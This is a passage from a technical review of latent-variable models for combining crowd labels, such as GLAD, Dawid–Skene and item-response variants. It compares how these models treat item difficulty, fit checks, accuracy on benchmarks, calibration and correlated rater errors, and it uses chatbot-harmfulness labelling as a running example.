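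That constant ratio explains why difficulty can change the consensus label as well as its probability. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them so easy that everyone labelled them correctly. On the hard half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4%, and majority vote 11.2%. (These errors fit a ratio of 1 good rater to 25 bad ones. The paper gives the ratio as 25 to 1, but majority vote would then almost never be wrong.) Over all the images, a good rater averages 97.5% accuracy and a bad one 77%, so Dawid and Skene's model gives a good rater's label about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, a good rater's label should count 18 times as much as a bad one's.

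Whitehill and colleagues fitted GLAD by EM. The expectation step is the same weighted vote as before, but the weights now also depend on the item. The maximisation step can no longer be done by counting, so they estimated abilities and difficulties by gradient ascent, which moves the parameters uphill in small steps. Fitting the model to a million images took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

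Both parameters also have priors. Ability has a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so about one rater in six is adversarial under the prior. The logarithm of *γ* has the same prior. A typical rater is then right on 94% of typical items, and on 73% of items one standard deviation harder.

### Subtracting difficulty: hard items mislead

Han and colleagues kept the Rasch model's subtraction. In the simplest form of their model, the log-odds of a correct label are *α*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ, where *β*ᵢ is the item's difficulty. On an item with *β* = 0, C's log-odds are 2.20 and A's and B's are 0.41, as before. Raising *β* to 1 lowers all three by 1, so C is right 77% of the time, while A and B, with log-odds of −0.59, are right only 36% of the time.

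If C alone says "harmful", the probability of harm rises from 0.80 to 0.92. A and B are now more often wrong than right, so their "harmless" labels count as evidence of harm. Awkwardly, this also means that their "harmful" labels count as evidence against harm, even when all three raters agree. The table compares the two forms of difficulty, again with half of all responses harmful. Its last row adds a guessing parameter, *λ*, explained below.

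| Response | C right | A, B right | P(harmful), only C says so | P(harmful), all say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difficulty | 90% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| GLAD, *γ* halved | 75% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| GLAD, *γ* quartered | 63% | 53% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction, *β* = 1 | 77% | 36% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Subtraction, *β* = 2 | 55% | 17% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Subtraction, *β* = 2, *λ* = 0.5 | 77% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.87 |

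At *β* = 1, a unanimous vote provides no evidence about the true label, and at *β* = 2 it is strong evidence that all three raters are wrong. In GLAD, a unanimous vote by raters with positive ability can become weaker evidence that they are right, but it never becomes evidence that they are wrong.

The better form depends on why items are hard. If a response is garbled or breaks off halfway, raters who cannot tell what it means will guess, and GLAD describes them well. If a harmful response opens with a reassuring disclaimer, weaker raters will mostly get it wrong while a careful one gets it right, and only the subtractive form allows for that. Accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no question means that something about the item misleads raters, whereas in an ordinary examination it can occur simply because a hard question has many wrong answers.

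### Discrimination and guessing

The full model of Han and colleagues has three parameters per item:

Pr(correct) = *λ*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) × logit⁻¹[*δ*ᵢ(*α*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)].

Each rater has two abilities. *α*ⱼ is the rater's sensitivity ability if the item is truly harmful and their specificity ability if it is harmless. The item's difficulty, *β*ᵢ, is the same in both cases.

The discrimination *δ*ᵢ sets how sharply an item separates raters whose ability exceeds its difficulty from those whose ability falls short. At *β* = 1 and *δ* = 1, C is right 77% of the time and A 36%. Doubling *δ* widens the gap, to 92% and 23%, and halving *δ* narrows it, to 65% and 43%. Test designers look for questions with high discrimination, but people who label text or images have to work with the material they have. Han and colleagues expect many of these items to have low discrimination because the signal in such material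 varies naturally.

The guessing parameter *λ*ᵢ is the probability that a rater who doesn't know the answer is right, so it sets a floor on accuracy. As difficulty grows, accuracy falls to zero if *λ* = 0, but only to one half if *λ* = 0.5. With *λ* = 0.5, the logistic term becomes the probability that the rater knows the answer. Romney and colleagues' formula for informants has the same form.

On a yes-or-no question, a floor of at least 0.5 prevents the model from concluding that raters who all agree are all wrong, as the last row of the table shows. A lower floor still allows that conclusion because if *λ* = 0.2, for example, raters are wrong 80% of the time on a hopelessly hard item, so their agreement is evidence that they are wrong.

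Han and colleagues estimate *λ* for each item instead of fixing it at 0.5. These are their priors, with the range that holds the middle 95% of each:

| Parameter | Prior | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence *π* | Beta(2, 2) | 9% to 91% |
| Ability on positive items | Normal(1, 2) | sensitivity of 5% to 99%, median 73% |
| Ability on negative items | Normal(2, 2) | specificity of 13% to 99.7%, median 88% |
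| Difficulty *β* | Normal(0, 1) | −2 to 2 |
| Discrimination *δ* | LogNormal(0, 0.25) | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Guessing *λ* | Beta(2, 2) | 9% to 91% |

The percentages for ability apply to an item with *β* = 0, *δ* = 1 and *λ* = 0, without a constraint that Han and colleagues add to exclude adversarial raters. The prior on *λ* is symmetric around 0.5, so if an item is so hard that nobody knows the answer, a unanimous vote does not change the probability.

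The priors also fix the scale. Without them or some other convention, a difficulty of 1 would have no definite meaning, because the model's probabilities stay the same if we add 1 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination. GLAD's parameters can also be rescaled, since doubling every *α* and halving every *γ* leaves their products unchanged.

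The constraint on raters requires a rater's sensitivity and specificity on an item of zero difficulty to sum to more than 1 + *λ*, where *λ* is the guessing parameter. A spammer's sensitivity and specificity sum to one, so the full model cannot represent a spammer on such an item unless *λ* is zero, which matters for crowdsourced data.

### Recovering the simpler models

By fixing some parameters and tying others together, an analyst can turn the full model into most of the models described so far.

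| What the analyst fixes | Pr(correct) | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0, *δ* = 1 | logit⁻¹(*α*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ), two abilities per rater | Dawid–Skene with difficulty |
| *λ* = 0, *δ* = 1, *β* = 0 | logit⁻¹(*α*ⱼ), two abilities per rater | Dawid–Skene |
| *λ* = 0, *δ* = 1, sensitivity = specificity | logit⁻¹(*α*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ) | Rasch without an answer key |
| *λ* = 0, *β* = 0, sensitivity = specificity | logit⁻¹(*δ*ᵢ*α*ⱼ) | GLAD |
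| All of these, and all raters alike | logit⁻¹(*α*) | Majority vote |

The fourth row shows that Whitehill and colleagues' inverse difficulty is the same quantity as Han and colleagues' discrimination. The two models have different priors, though. GLAD's prior lets *γ* range from about 0.4 to 19, while the prior on *δ* keeps most items within a factor of 1.6 of one another. The last row matches majority vote if both categories are equally common and the raters do better than chance.

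Han and colleagues recommend one ability per rater when the categories have no natural order, as when a rater chooses between two brands. The same holds for a choice between two chatbot responses shown in random order, because the labels "first" and "second" then have no meaning. When the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", raters may well favor one of them, so two abilities per rater are safer.

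Han and colleagues fitted 18 of the 32 possible combinations of these restrictions. Most of the others are redundant. For example, if all raters are alike, we cannot separate an item's difficulty from its discrimination, because each item has only one accuracy to estimate. On their dental X-rays, every model that passed the fit checks included difficulty, and Dawid and Skene's model failed.

### Estimating difficulty from a handful of labels

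A rater may label hundreds of items, but an item rarely gets more than ten labels. Suppose raters A, B and C each label the same 100 responses, which gives 300 labels. Dawid and Skene's model has seven parameters to estimate. Adding difficulty brings the number to 107, and the full model, with discrimination and guessing, has 307, more than there are labels. Labelling more responses doesn't help, because each new response adds its own difficulty to estimate, so the only remedy is to collect more labels per response.

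An analyst would learn little about a response's difficulty, *β*, from three labels, even knowing the prevalence and the three raters' abilities exactly. The prior of Han and colleagues gives *β* a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If C alone says "harmful", the estimate rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.83. If all three say "harmful", the estimate falls to −0.4 but the standard deviation rises to 1.05, because the response could be easy and all three raters right, or very hard and all three wrong.

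Without a prior on difficulty, the second explanation can fit the labels better. If all three raters say "harmful", the labels are most probable when the response is either extremely easy and harmful or extremely hard and harmless. The probability of the labels approaches the prevalence of harm, *π*, in the first case and 1 − *π* in the second. At a prevalence of 20%, an analyst who chose the difficulty that makes the labels most probable would therefore conclude that the response is harmless. GLAD without a prior has the opposite problem. Its best estimate of *γ* is infinite for any unanimous item, so the consensus label becomes certain even if only two raters labelled the item.

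A prior on difficulty makes extreme values unlikely, and averaging over the plausible values gives a sensible answer. With the prior of Han and colleagues and a prevalence of one half, a unanimous "harmful" gives a probability of harm of 0.88, compared with 0.95 if the response is known to be of ordinary difficulty. If C alone says "harmful", the average probability is 0.85. An analyst can therefore allow for difficulty in the consensus labels without knowing which responses are difficult. Han and colleagues compute the average by drawing many samples of all the parameters from their joint distribution. GLAD's EM algorithm estimates a single value of *γ* for each item and does not account for the uncertainty around it.

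Paun and colleagues gave item difficulty a hierarchical prior, as they had done for raters. Even so, they found the *Phrase Detectives* data, with a median of seven labels per item, too sparse for either of their models with item difficulty, and fitted those models only to the three datasets with ten labels per item. In Whitehill and colleagues' simulations, which used 2,000 images and between 4 and 20 raters, the difficulty estimates approached the true values as the number of raters grew.

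Another remedy is to share information across items. Han and colleagues suggest predicting a question's difficulty from the school grade of the textbook it came from, and its guessing parameter from the number of options. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of GLAD for scarce labels in which rater features shift ability and item features shift difficulty. For a chatbot's responses, a developer might use length, topic, and whether the response contains a disclaimer as item features. If responses with disclaimers tend to divide the raters, the model can treat a new response with a disclaimer as hard after only two or three labels.

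A cruder method is to give every item in a group the same difficulty. In *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) did this for web search, where raters judged how relevant a page was to a query, and all pages for the same query shared a difficulty. Lakshminarayanan and Teh were sceptical of using item features to predict difficulty, because it is seldom obvious what makes an image or a text hard for people.

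A neural network can find the features. In *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on the raters' labels. For each label, they recorded how far the classifier's probability for it exceeded the highest probability for any other class, and averaged this margin over training. They then averaged the margins for each image, giving more weight to raters the model estimated to be more reliable on that kind of image. A low average marks an image as ambiguous or mislabelled.

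When images had many labels, the score ranked them much as the raters' disagreement did. When labels were scarce, disagreement became uninformative, but the score still identified ambiguous images because the classifier had learned from similar ones. Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the network carries over to the score. An image can therefore look ambiguous because the network classifies it poorly, even if people find it easy.

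### More than two categories

With more than two categories, a rater who makes an error could have chosen any of several wrong labels. The version of GLAD that Jin and colleagues describe divides the probability of an error evenly among them. If a rater is right 70% of the time on an item with four possible labels, each wrong label gets 10%. This adds no parameters, but it ignores that raters confuse some categories more than others.

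Paun and colleagues gave every item a separate difficulty for each label. If *a*ⱼ(*k*, *ℓ*) measures rater *j*'s tendency to give label *ℓ* to items of true category *k*, and *d*ᵢ(*ℓ*) is item *i*'s resistance to that label, then

Pr(rater *j* gives item *i* label *ℓ* | true category *k*) ∝ exp[*a*ⱼ(*k*, *ℓ*) − *d*ᵢ(*ℓ*)].

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst divides by the sum over all labels so that the probabilities add up to one. With this model, one wrong label can be more likely than the others for a particular item. Han and colleagues give the example of a picture of a border collie, which people may mistake for one other breed, so a single wrong label has low resistance. They contrast it with a picture so unclear that any answer is possible and no label stands out.

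These models need more parameters per item, and each parameter is harder to interpret. Paun and colleagues warn that the difficulty values do not by themselves show whether an item is easy or hard. In their second model, which treats all raters as alike, "difficulty" describes which labels an item tends to receive. Paun and colleagues suggest looking instead at how uncertain the fitted model is about the item's true category.

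Ability can also have several dimensions. Jin and colleagues review extensions of GLAD that represent ability and difficulty as lists of numbers, with one number per area of expertise, then multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. Such a model can give more weight to a chemist's labels on synthesis instructions and to a lawyer's labels on contract advice, provided each has labelled enough items of both kinds.

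### Ordered scales

Raters often grade severity or quality on a scale, say from 1 to 5. A model with unordered categories treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the true value is 5. Lakshminarayanan and Teh instead gave each item a true value on a continuous line. A rater perceives this value with normally distributed error and reports the nearest whole number. The precision of the error (one divided by its variance) is the rater's expertise divided by the item's difficulty. A separate parameter gives each rater's probability of ignoring the item and choosing a grade at random.

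Suppose a response has a true severity of 3.2 and a rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rater reports a 3 with probability 0.65, a 4 with probability 0.27 and a 2 with probability 0.08. If the item is four times as difficult, the standard deviation doubles and the probability of a 3 falls to 0.38. As in GLAD, difficulty spreads the grades around the true value and does not shift them all in the same wrong direction. Only the product of expertise and inverse difficulty affects the grades, so Lakshminarayanan and Teh fixed the prior on inverse difficulty to separate the two.

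Raters may also use the scale differently. A graded-response model handles this with cut points. It gives the probability of a grade of *k* or higher as logit⁻¹[*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ)], where *θ* is the true quality, *β*ₖ is the cut point for grade *k*, and *α* sets how steeply the probability rises around that cut point. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this model to LLM judges by giving the same judge several wordings of its prompt, including one with a typo and one paraphrase. Each wording has its own cut points and steepness, which take the place of a test question's difficulty and discrimination.

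In educational testing there are two layers of difficulty to keep apart, because a student answers a question and a rater then grades the answer. The hierarchical rater model of Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, treats each layer separately. First, the student's proficiency and the question's difficulty determine an ideal rating *ξ*, the grade that a perfectly reliable and unbiased rater would give. Each actual rater then gives grade *k* with a probability proportional to

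exp[−(*k* − *ξ* − *φ*)² / (2*ψ*²)],

where *φ* is the rater's leniency and *ψ* their inconsistency. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A severe rater with *φ* = −0.6 and *ψ* = 0.5 gives it a 2 about 59% of the time and a 3 about 39% of the time. The ideal rating corresponds to the true category in Dawid and Skene's model, and *φ* and *ψ* replace the whole confusion matrix with two numbers. If the student is a chatbot and the question a prompt, "difficulty" now means how hard it is to respond well. It no longer means how hard the response is to grade.

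Patz and colleagues developed this model to correct the older Facets, or many-facet Rasch, model, which subtracts question difficulty and rater severity from proficiency in a single step. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, researchers have recently used the Facets model to measure the severity and consistency of LLM raters. Its usual version treats all ratings as independent given the student's proficiency, even when several raters have graded the same answer. As the number of raters grows, its estimate of proficiency therefore appears to become infinitely precise, although the student has answered no more questions. Patz and colleagues cite simulations in which the standard errors were already much too small with two raters per answer.

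A simplified calculation with normal errors shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's responses varies between prompts with variance 1, and each rating adds an independent error, also with variance 1. If ten raters each rate the responses to ten prompts, the variance of the chatbot's average score is 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.11. An analyst who treated the 100 ratings as independent would compute 2/100 = 0.02. Adding raters cannot bring the true variance below 0.10, but doubling the number of prompts would halve it.

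## Whether item terms improve fit and labels

Giving every item its own difficulty adds hundreds or thousands of parameters to a model. These parameters may help the model describe the ratings without making its consensus labels more accurate. Han and colleagues fitted 18 versions of their model to two datasets to examine whether item terms improve the fit. Measuring label accuracy requires benchmarks with known answers.

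### Two tests of fit

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. The analyst draws parameter values from the fitted model, simulates a complete set of labels from them, computes a statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. A value close to 0 or 1 means the model rarely produces a statistic like the real one.

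Suppose five raters are each right on 95% of plain responses and 45% of misleading ones. Given 2,000 responses of each kind, they would be unanimous on about 1,685 of the 4,000. A Dawid–Skene model that matches how often pairs of these raters agree gives each rater an accuracy of 82% and predicts about 1,485 unanimous responses. Almost none of its simulated datasets would reach 1,685, so comparing the counts would show that the model leaves out differences in item difficulty. Han and colleagues checked two similar statistics, the number of positive labels from each rater and the number on each item.

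The second test measures how well the model predicts data left out of the fit. The analyst leaves out each data point in turn, predicts it from the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The sum of these logarithms is the expected log predictive density, or elpd. A label the model considered 80% likely adds log 0.8 = −0.22, and one it considered 50% likely adds −0.69, so scores closer to zero are better. Elpd only ranks models, so the best-scoring model may still fit badly.

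### Eighteen models on two datasets

In the first dataset, five dentists looked for caries in about 4,000 X-rays. In the second, crowd workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Han and colleagues report nearly 200 workers and roughly 3,000 pairs for this benchmark, but Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, report 800 pairs with ten labels each from 164 workers. The latter figures match the entailment data in the earlier comparisons.

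The table shows eight of the 18 models. The p-values are for positive labels per rater and per item, in that order.

| Model | X-rays: p-values | X-rays: elpd | Pairs: p-values | Pairs: elpd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters and items alike | <0.001, <0.001 | −9605 | <0.001, <0.001 | −5489 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462, <0.001 | −8750 | 0.021, 0.002 | −5084 |
| Dawid–Skene with difficulty | 0.468, 0.218 | −8699 | 0.020, 0.006 | −5097 |
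| The same with discrimination | 0.046, 0.289 | −8697 | 0.020, 0.003 | −5103 |
| Full model, with guessing | 0.120, 0.010 | −8679 | <0.001, <0.001 | −5123 |
| GLAD | <0.001, <0.001 | −8669 | <0.001, <0.001 | −5545 |
| Difficulty and discrimination, one ability per rater | 0.325, <0.001 | −8193 | <0.001, <0.001 | −5558 |
| Difficulty only, all raters alike | <0.001, <0.001 | −9773 | <0.001, <0.001 | −4738 |

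On the X-rays, Dawid and Skene's model reproduces how many positives each dentist gave, but it produces too many X-rays on which the dentists split. Adding a difficulty term corrects this and raises elpd by 51, or 0.013 per X-ray, so the model gives the labels on an average X-ray a probability about 1.3% higher. The full model has the best elpd of the three that Han and colleagues accept, but its p-value for votes per X-ray is only 0.010.

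The model with the best elpd on the X-rays, −8193, fails that check. It differs from the version with discrimination only in giving each dentist one ability instead of two, yet its elpd is 504 points higher. With 4,000 X-rays, overfitting from five extra parameters should not lower elpd by nearly that much. The gap, which is ten times as large as the gain from adding difficulty, more likely comes from the priors, the fitting or the way elpd was approximated.

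The sentence pairs give less support to item terms. No model has a p-value above 0.011 for votes per pair. Dawid and Skene's model beats the version with difficulty by 13 points, but Han and colleagues report no standard errors, so the difference could be noise. All eight models that give each worker a separate, single ability score between −5544 and −5572. Treating each of 8,000 labels as a coin flip would score −5545. Majority vote is right on about 90% of these pairs, so the labels contain plenty of information that these fits did not capture.

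The model with the best score on the pairs is useless for labelling them. It treats all workers alike and gives each pair its own difficulty *β*, so that the log-odds of a correct label are −*β*. The model can predict votes because each pair has its own rate of "yes" labels. But under the paper's prior, *β* is as likely to be positive as negative, so ten "yes" votes are equally good evidence for an easy pair where the answer is yes and a misleading pair where it is no. The probability of "yes" therefore stays at the prevalence, however the workers vote.

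Han and colleagues conclude that models with item terms fit better, pass the checks and improve elpd. Their X-ray results support this for difficulty terms. For the sentence pairs, their only evidence is a plot in which votes simulated from the difficulty models look closer to the real votes than those simulated from Dawid and Skene's model.

### Accuracy when the answers are known

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compares consensus labels with expert answers on six datasets. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of items assigned to a category that belong to it) with recall (the share of items belonging to a category that are assigned to it). The last column gives results for a model with both item difficulty and a separate pattern of confusions for each rater.

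| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Rasch without a key | Difficulty and confusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| Entailment | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
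| CIFAR-10H images | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N images | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

Replacing majority vote with a model of the raters usually helps much more than adding item terms to that model. On the 720 entailment pairs, majority vote gets about 60 wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 51, and the best item model 50. On the animals, where people confuse particular species, modeling those confusions matters more than modeling item difficulty.

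Majority vote does as well as any other method when 51 people have labelled each image. It also beats Dawid and Skene's model on CIFAR-10N, where each image has only three labels. With ten categories, that model has to estimate 90 error rates for each of 747 raters, who supplied about 200 labels each.

Wullschleger and colleagues also refitted each item model with the true answers supplied and compared the two sets of parameters. The two estimates of rater ability correlated strongly on every dataset except CIFAR-10N. The estimates of item difficulty agreed less consistently, those of discrimination agreed less still, and the guessing parameter was the hardest to recover. These models are therefore more reliable for ranking raters than for identifying hard items.

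Simulations can overstate how much a model improves on majority vote with real data. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), 12 simulated raters of very uneven accuracy supplied three to seven labels for each of 1,500 items. Dawid and Skene's model beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, or by 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two adversarial raters. But the simulated items were all equally hard, as the model assumes.

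The same weighting can make labels worse when items differ in kind. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case in which Dawid and Skene's model puts most weight on raters who are expert in only one type of item, and so mislabels the other type. Suppose a tenth of responses are in a foreign language and the rest are in English. Rater C is right on 99% of the English responses but 30% of the foreign-language ones, while A and B are each right on 75% of both. C's overall accuracy is 92%, so the model gives C more weight than A and B combined. Its consensus is then right on 30% of the foreign-language responses, compared with 67.5% for majority vote. Checking the labels alone would not reveal this, because the three raters' errors are independent across the whole dataset and the model fits perfectly.

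### When positives are rare

*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which majority vote becomes accurate on every category, however rare, as the number of independent raters grows. For a yes-or-no question, the raters' average accuracy must exceed one half in each category. If 40% of raters catch 90% of harmful responses and the rest catch 20%, the average rater catches 48%. As more raters are added in the same proportions, the majority vote eventually misses nearly every harmful response.

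Their own model, CC-Rasch, gives each rater a separate ability for each category, and each item a separate difficulty for each category it might belong to. Over 16 yes-or-no datasets, it found 86% of the items in the rarer category on average, compared with 81% for Dawid and Skene's model, 73% for majority vote and 72% for GLAD. GLAD's single ability per rater is a handicap here. On the four datasets with fewer than five labels per item, only CC-Rasch beat majority vote, finding 82% of the rarer-category items compared with 69%. Dawid and Skene's model found 68% and GLAD 52%.

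Higher recall often came with lower precision. In the table, the first number is recall on the rare category and the second is F1 averaged over both categories.

| Dataset | Rare category | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CC-Rasch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 12% | 3 | 61%, 0.77 | 64%, 0.84 | 52%, 0.80 | 83%, 0.71 |
| Amazon sentiment | 10% | 8 | 83%, 0.91 | 84%, 0.90 | 83%, 0.90 | 94%, 0.76 |
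| Jigsaw toxicity | 14% | 20 | 92%, 0.98 | 97%, 0.98 | 98%, 0.97 | 96%, 0.92 |

The figures for the products imply that CC-Rasch put about 26% of items in the rare category when only 12% belonged there. They also imply that about 39% of its rare-category labels were right, compared with about 82% for Dawid and Skene's model. CC-Rasch would suit a developer who plans to have an expert review every flagged response, but it would give a developer who wants to report the rate of harm a figure about twice the true one. On the toxicity data, with 20 labels per item, Dawid and Skene's model had higher recall and F1 than CC-Rasch.

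### Combining labels with a classifier

Items with only one or two labels give these models little to work with, but a classifier trained on the whole dataset can supply evidence from similar items. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, average the two sources:

Pr(category *k*) = [*w*₀*p*₀(*k*) + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ(*k*)] / (*w*₀ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ).

Here *p*₀ is the classifier's prediction, made by a copy that did not see the item in training. Each rater's label becomes a prediction *p*ⱼ that gives the chosen category probability *P* and divides the rest equally among the others. *P* is the average share of raters who agree with the majority. A rater's weight is

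*w*ⱼ = 1 − (1 − *s*ⱼ) / (1 − *m*),

where *s*ⱼ is how often the rater agrees with others and *m* is how often the most common label matches the majority vote. The classifier's weight has the same form, with its accuracy against the majority vote in place of *s*ⱼ, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

Suppose *m* = 0.8, *P* = 0.9, and A agrees with other raters 88% of the time, so A's weight is 0.4. The classifier matches the majority 90% of the time, and responses have three labels on average, so the classifier's weight is 0.5 × √3 = 0.87. If only A has labelled a response, and labelled it harmful, but the classifier gives harm a probability of 0.1, the combined probability is (0.87 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 1.27 = 0.35.

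The formula can fail when positives are rare. If 95% of majority labels are "harmless", a rater who agrees with others 93% of the time gets a negative weight. Like other measures of agreement, the weights also reward shared mistakes, and a classifier trained on majority labels can learn those mistakes.

Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on three versions of CIFAR-10H. They used each method to rank images by how doubtful the majority label was. The hardest version used mostly weak raters and left some images with a single label. On that version, with the weaker of two classifiers, wrong labels were 18 times as common among CROWDLAB's 100 most doubtful images as in the whole set. The ratio was 16 for GLAD, 13 for Dawid and Skene's model and 6 for simple agreement. With about 50 labels per image, the ratio was 44 for both CROWDLAB and simple agreement. Giving all raters equal weight made CROWDLAB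 only slightly worse, so most of the benefit came from the classifier and from allowing for the number of labels.

### Training on label probabilities

A consensus label often becomes training data for a classifier. Practitioners usually keep only the most likely category, which treats a probability of 0.63 the same as one of 0.99. An item with a 0.63 probability of being positive can instead count as 0.63 of a positive example and 0.37 of a negative one.

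Han and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulation with 1,024 items and a logistic regression with 32 coefficients. They measured how far the estimated coefficients were from the true ones over 32 trials. Training on the most likely category gave the largest errors. Drawing each label at random according to its probability did better, and weighting the examples did better still. Fitting a linear regression directly to the log-odds worked best, even with added noise.

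Using each item's most likely category as its label does badly here because it discards how close the item was to the boundary. Items with a probability above one half become positives and the rest negatives, so a straight boundary separates the two groups perfectly. Larger coefficients then always fit the labels better, and only the prior or penalty keeps them finite. But the simulation used exact probabilities from the same regression that the classifier was being fitted to recover. A rating model's probabilities are estimates that reflect uncertainty about what the raters' labels mean, and this need not match how ambiguous the item's features are.

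Real data give a more mixed picture. Wullschleger and colleagues trained the same classifiers on four kinds of label and measured F1 on new items, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Majority label | Shares of the vote | Dawid–Skene probabilities | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking animals | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.909 |
| Music genres | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.697 |
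| Entailment | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10H images | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10N images | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.933 |

Vote shares beat the majority label on five datasets, although the difference on entailment is within the noise. Dawid and Skene's probabilities beat the majority label on three. On CIFAR-10H, vote shares also beat the true labels. If 30 of 51 people see a cat and 21 a dog, the classifier can learn from the shares that the image resembles both. Dawid and Skene's model turns the same votes into near certainty about one category, which discards that information.

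GLAD is also often too confident in its labels, despite its difficulty term. Singer, Arab and colleagues grouped consensus labels by their estimated probability of being right and compared that probability with the share in each group that were right. Over 39 datasets with human raters, the average gap was 12 percentage points for vote shares, which were usually too cautious, and 14 for both Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD, which were usually too confident. In Wullschleger and colleagues' own implementation, however, GLAD was better calibrated than Dawid and Skene's model on four of six datasets.

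Singer, Arab and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the gap to about 6 points for both models. On a yes-or-no question, this method divides every log-odds by the same number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91. The correction doesn't change which label is most likely, but choosing the divisor requires some items with known answers.

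## Raters who make the same mistakes

GLAD is often overconfident even though it accounts for item difficulty. One possible reason is that raters can share mistakes unrelated to difficulty.

### How shared errors inflate confidence

Suppose three raters are copies of one rater who is right 70% of the time, and half of all responses are harmful. If the copies call a response harmful, a model that assumes conditional independence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 three times, which gives odds of 12.7 to one, or a probability of 0.93. The true probability is 0.70, because the second and third labels only repeat the first.

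That calculation assumes the accuracies are known, and estimating them from the labels makes the result worse. Suppose only A and B are copies, while C errs independently and is right 80% of the time. A and B agree on every response, and C agrees with each of them on 62%. The formula that links agreement to accuracy gives (2*a* − 1)² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1 for A and B. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100% for the copies and 62% for C, which is actually the most accurate of the three.

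*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports this pattern in real data. Thirteen raters built on five language models answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Six were variants of Llama 3.2, which were right on 43% to 49% of the questions, and four were variants of Qwen2.5, which were right on 76% to 83%. A version of Dawid and Skene's model with one accuracy per rater gave the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. It was right on 50%, while majority vote was right on 62%. Its ranking of the raters had a correlation of −0.62 with their true ranking. The same code beat majority vote on simulated raters who erred independently, so the dependence caused the failure.

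Most raters are neither copies nor fully independent. If two raters have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

Pr(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity to separate chance overlap in errors from overlap due to correlation. Two independent raters who each err 30% of the time are both wrong on 9% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on 17%.

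### What difficulty terms leave out

Medical tests can err together for two reasons, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. All the tests may be less sensitive to mild disease, or several of them may measure the same biomarker. A difficulty term can represent mild disease, but not a biomarker that causes errors in only some of the tests.

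Suppose that disclaimers mislead raters A and B, while technical jargon misleads C and D. A tenth of the responses contain a disclaimer and another tenth contain jargon. Each rater is right 20% of the time on the kind of response that misleads them and 90% of the time on everything else, so all four are right 83% of the time overall. The errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.31, while those of A and C have a correlation of −0.03. A model with a single difficulty value per response would make the errors of every pair correlate, because that value moves the accuracy of all four raters in the same direction. A model with several dimensions of ability could separate the pairs, but it needs even more labels per response.

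A difficulty term can do harm when a cue misleads every rater. GLAD treats unanimous labels as evidence that the item is easy, and so assigns a higher probability to the wrong label they share.

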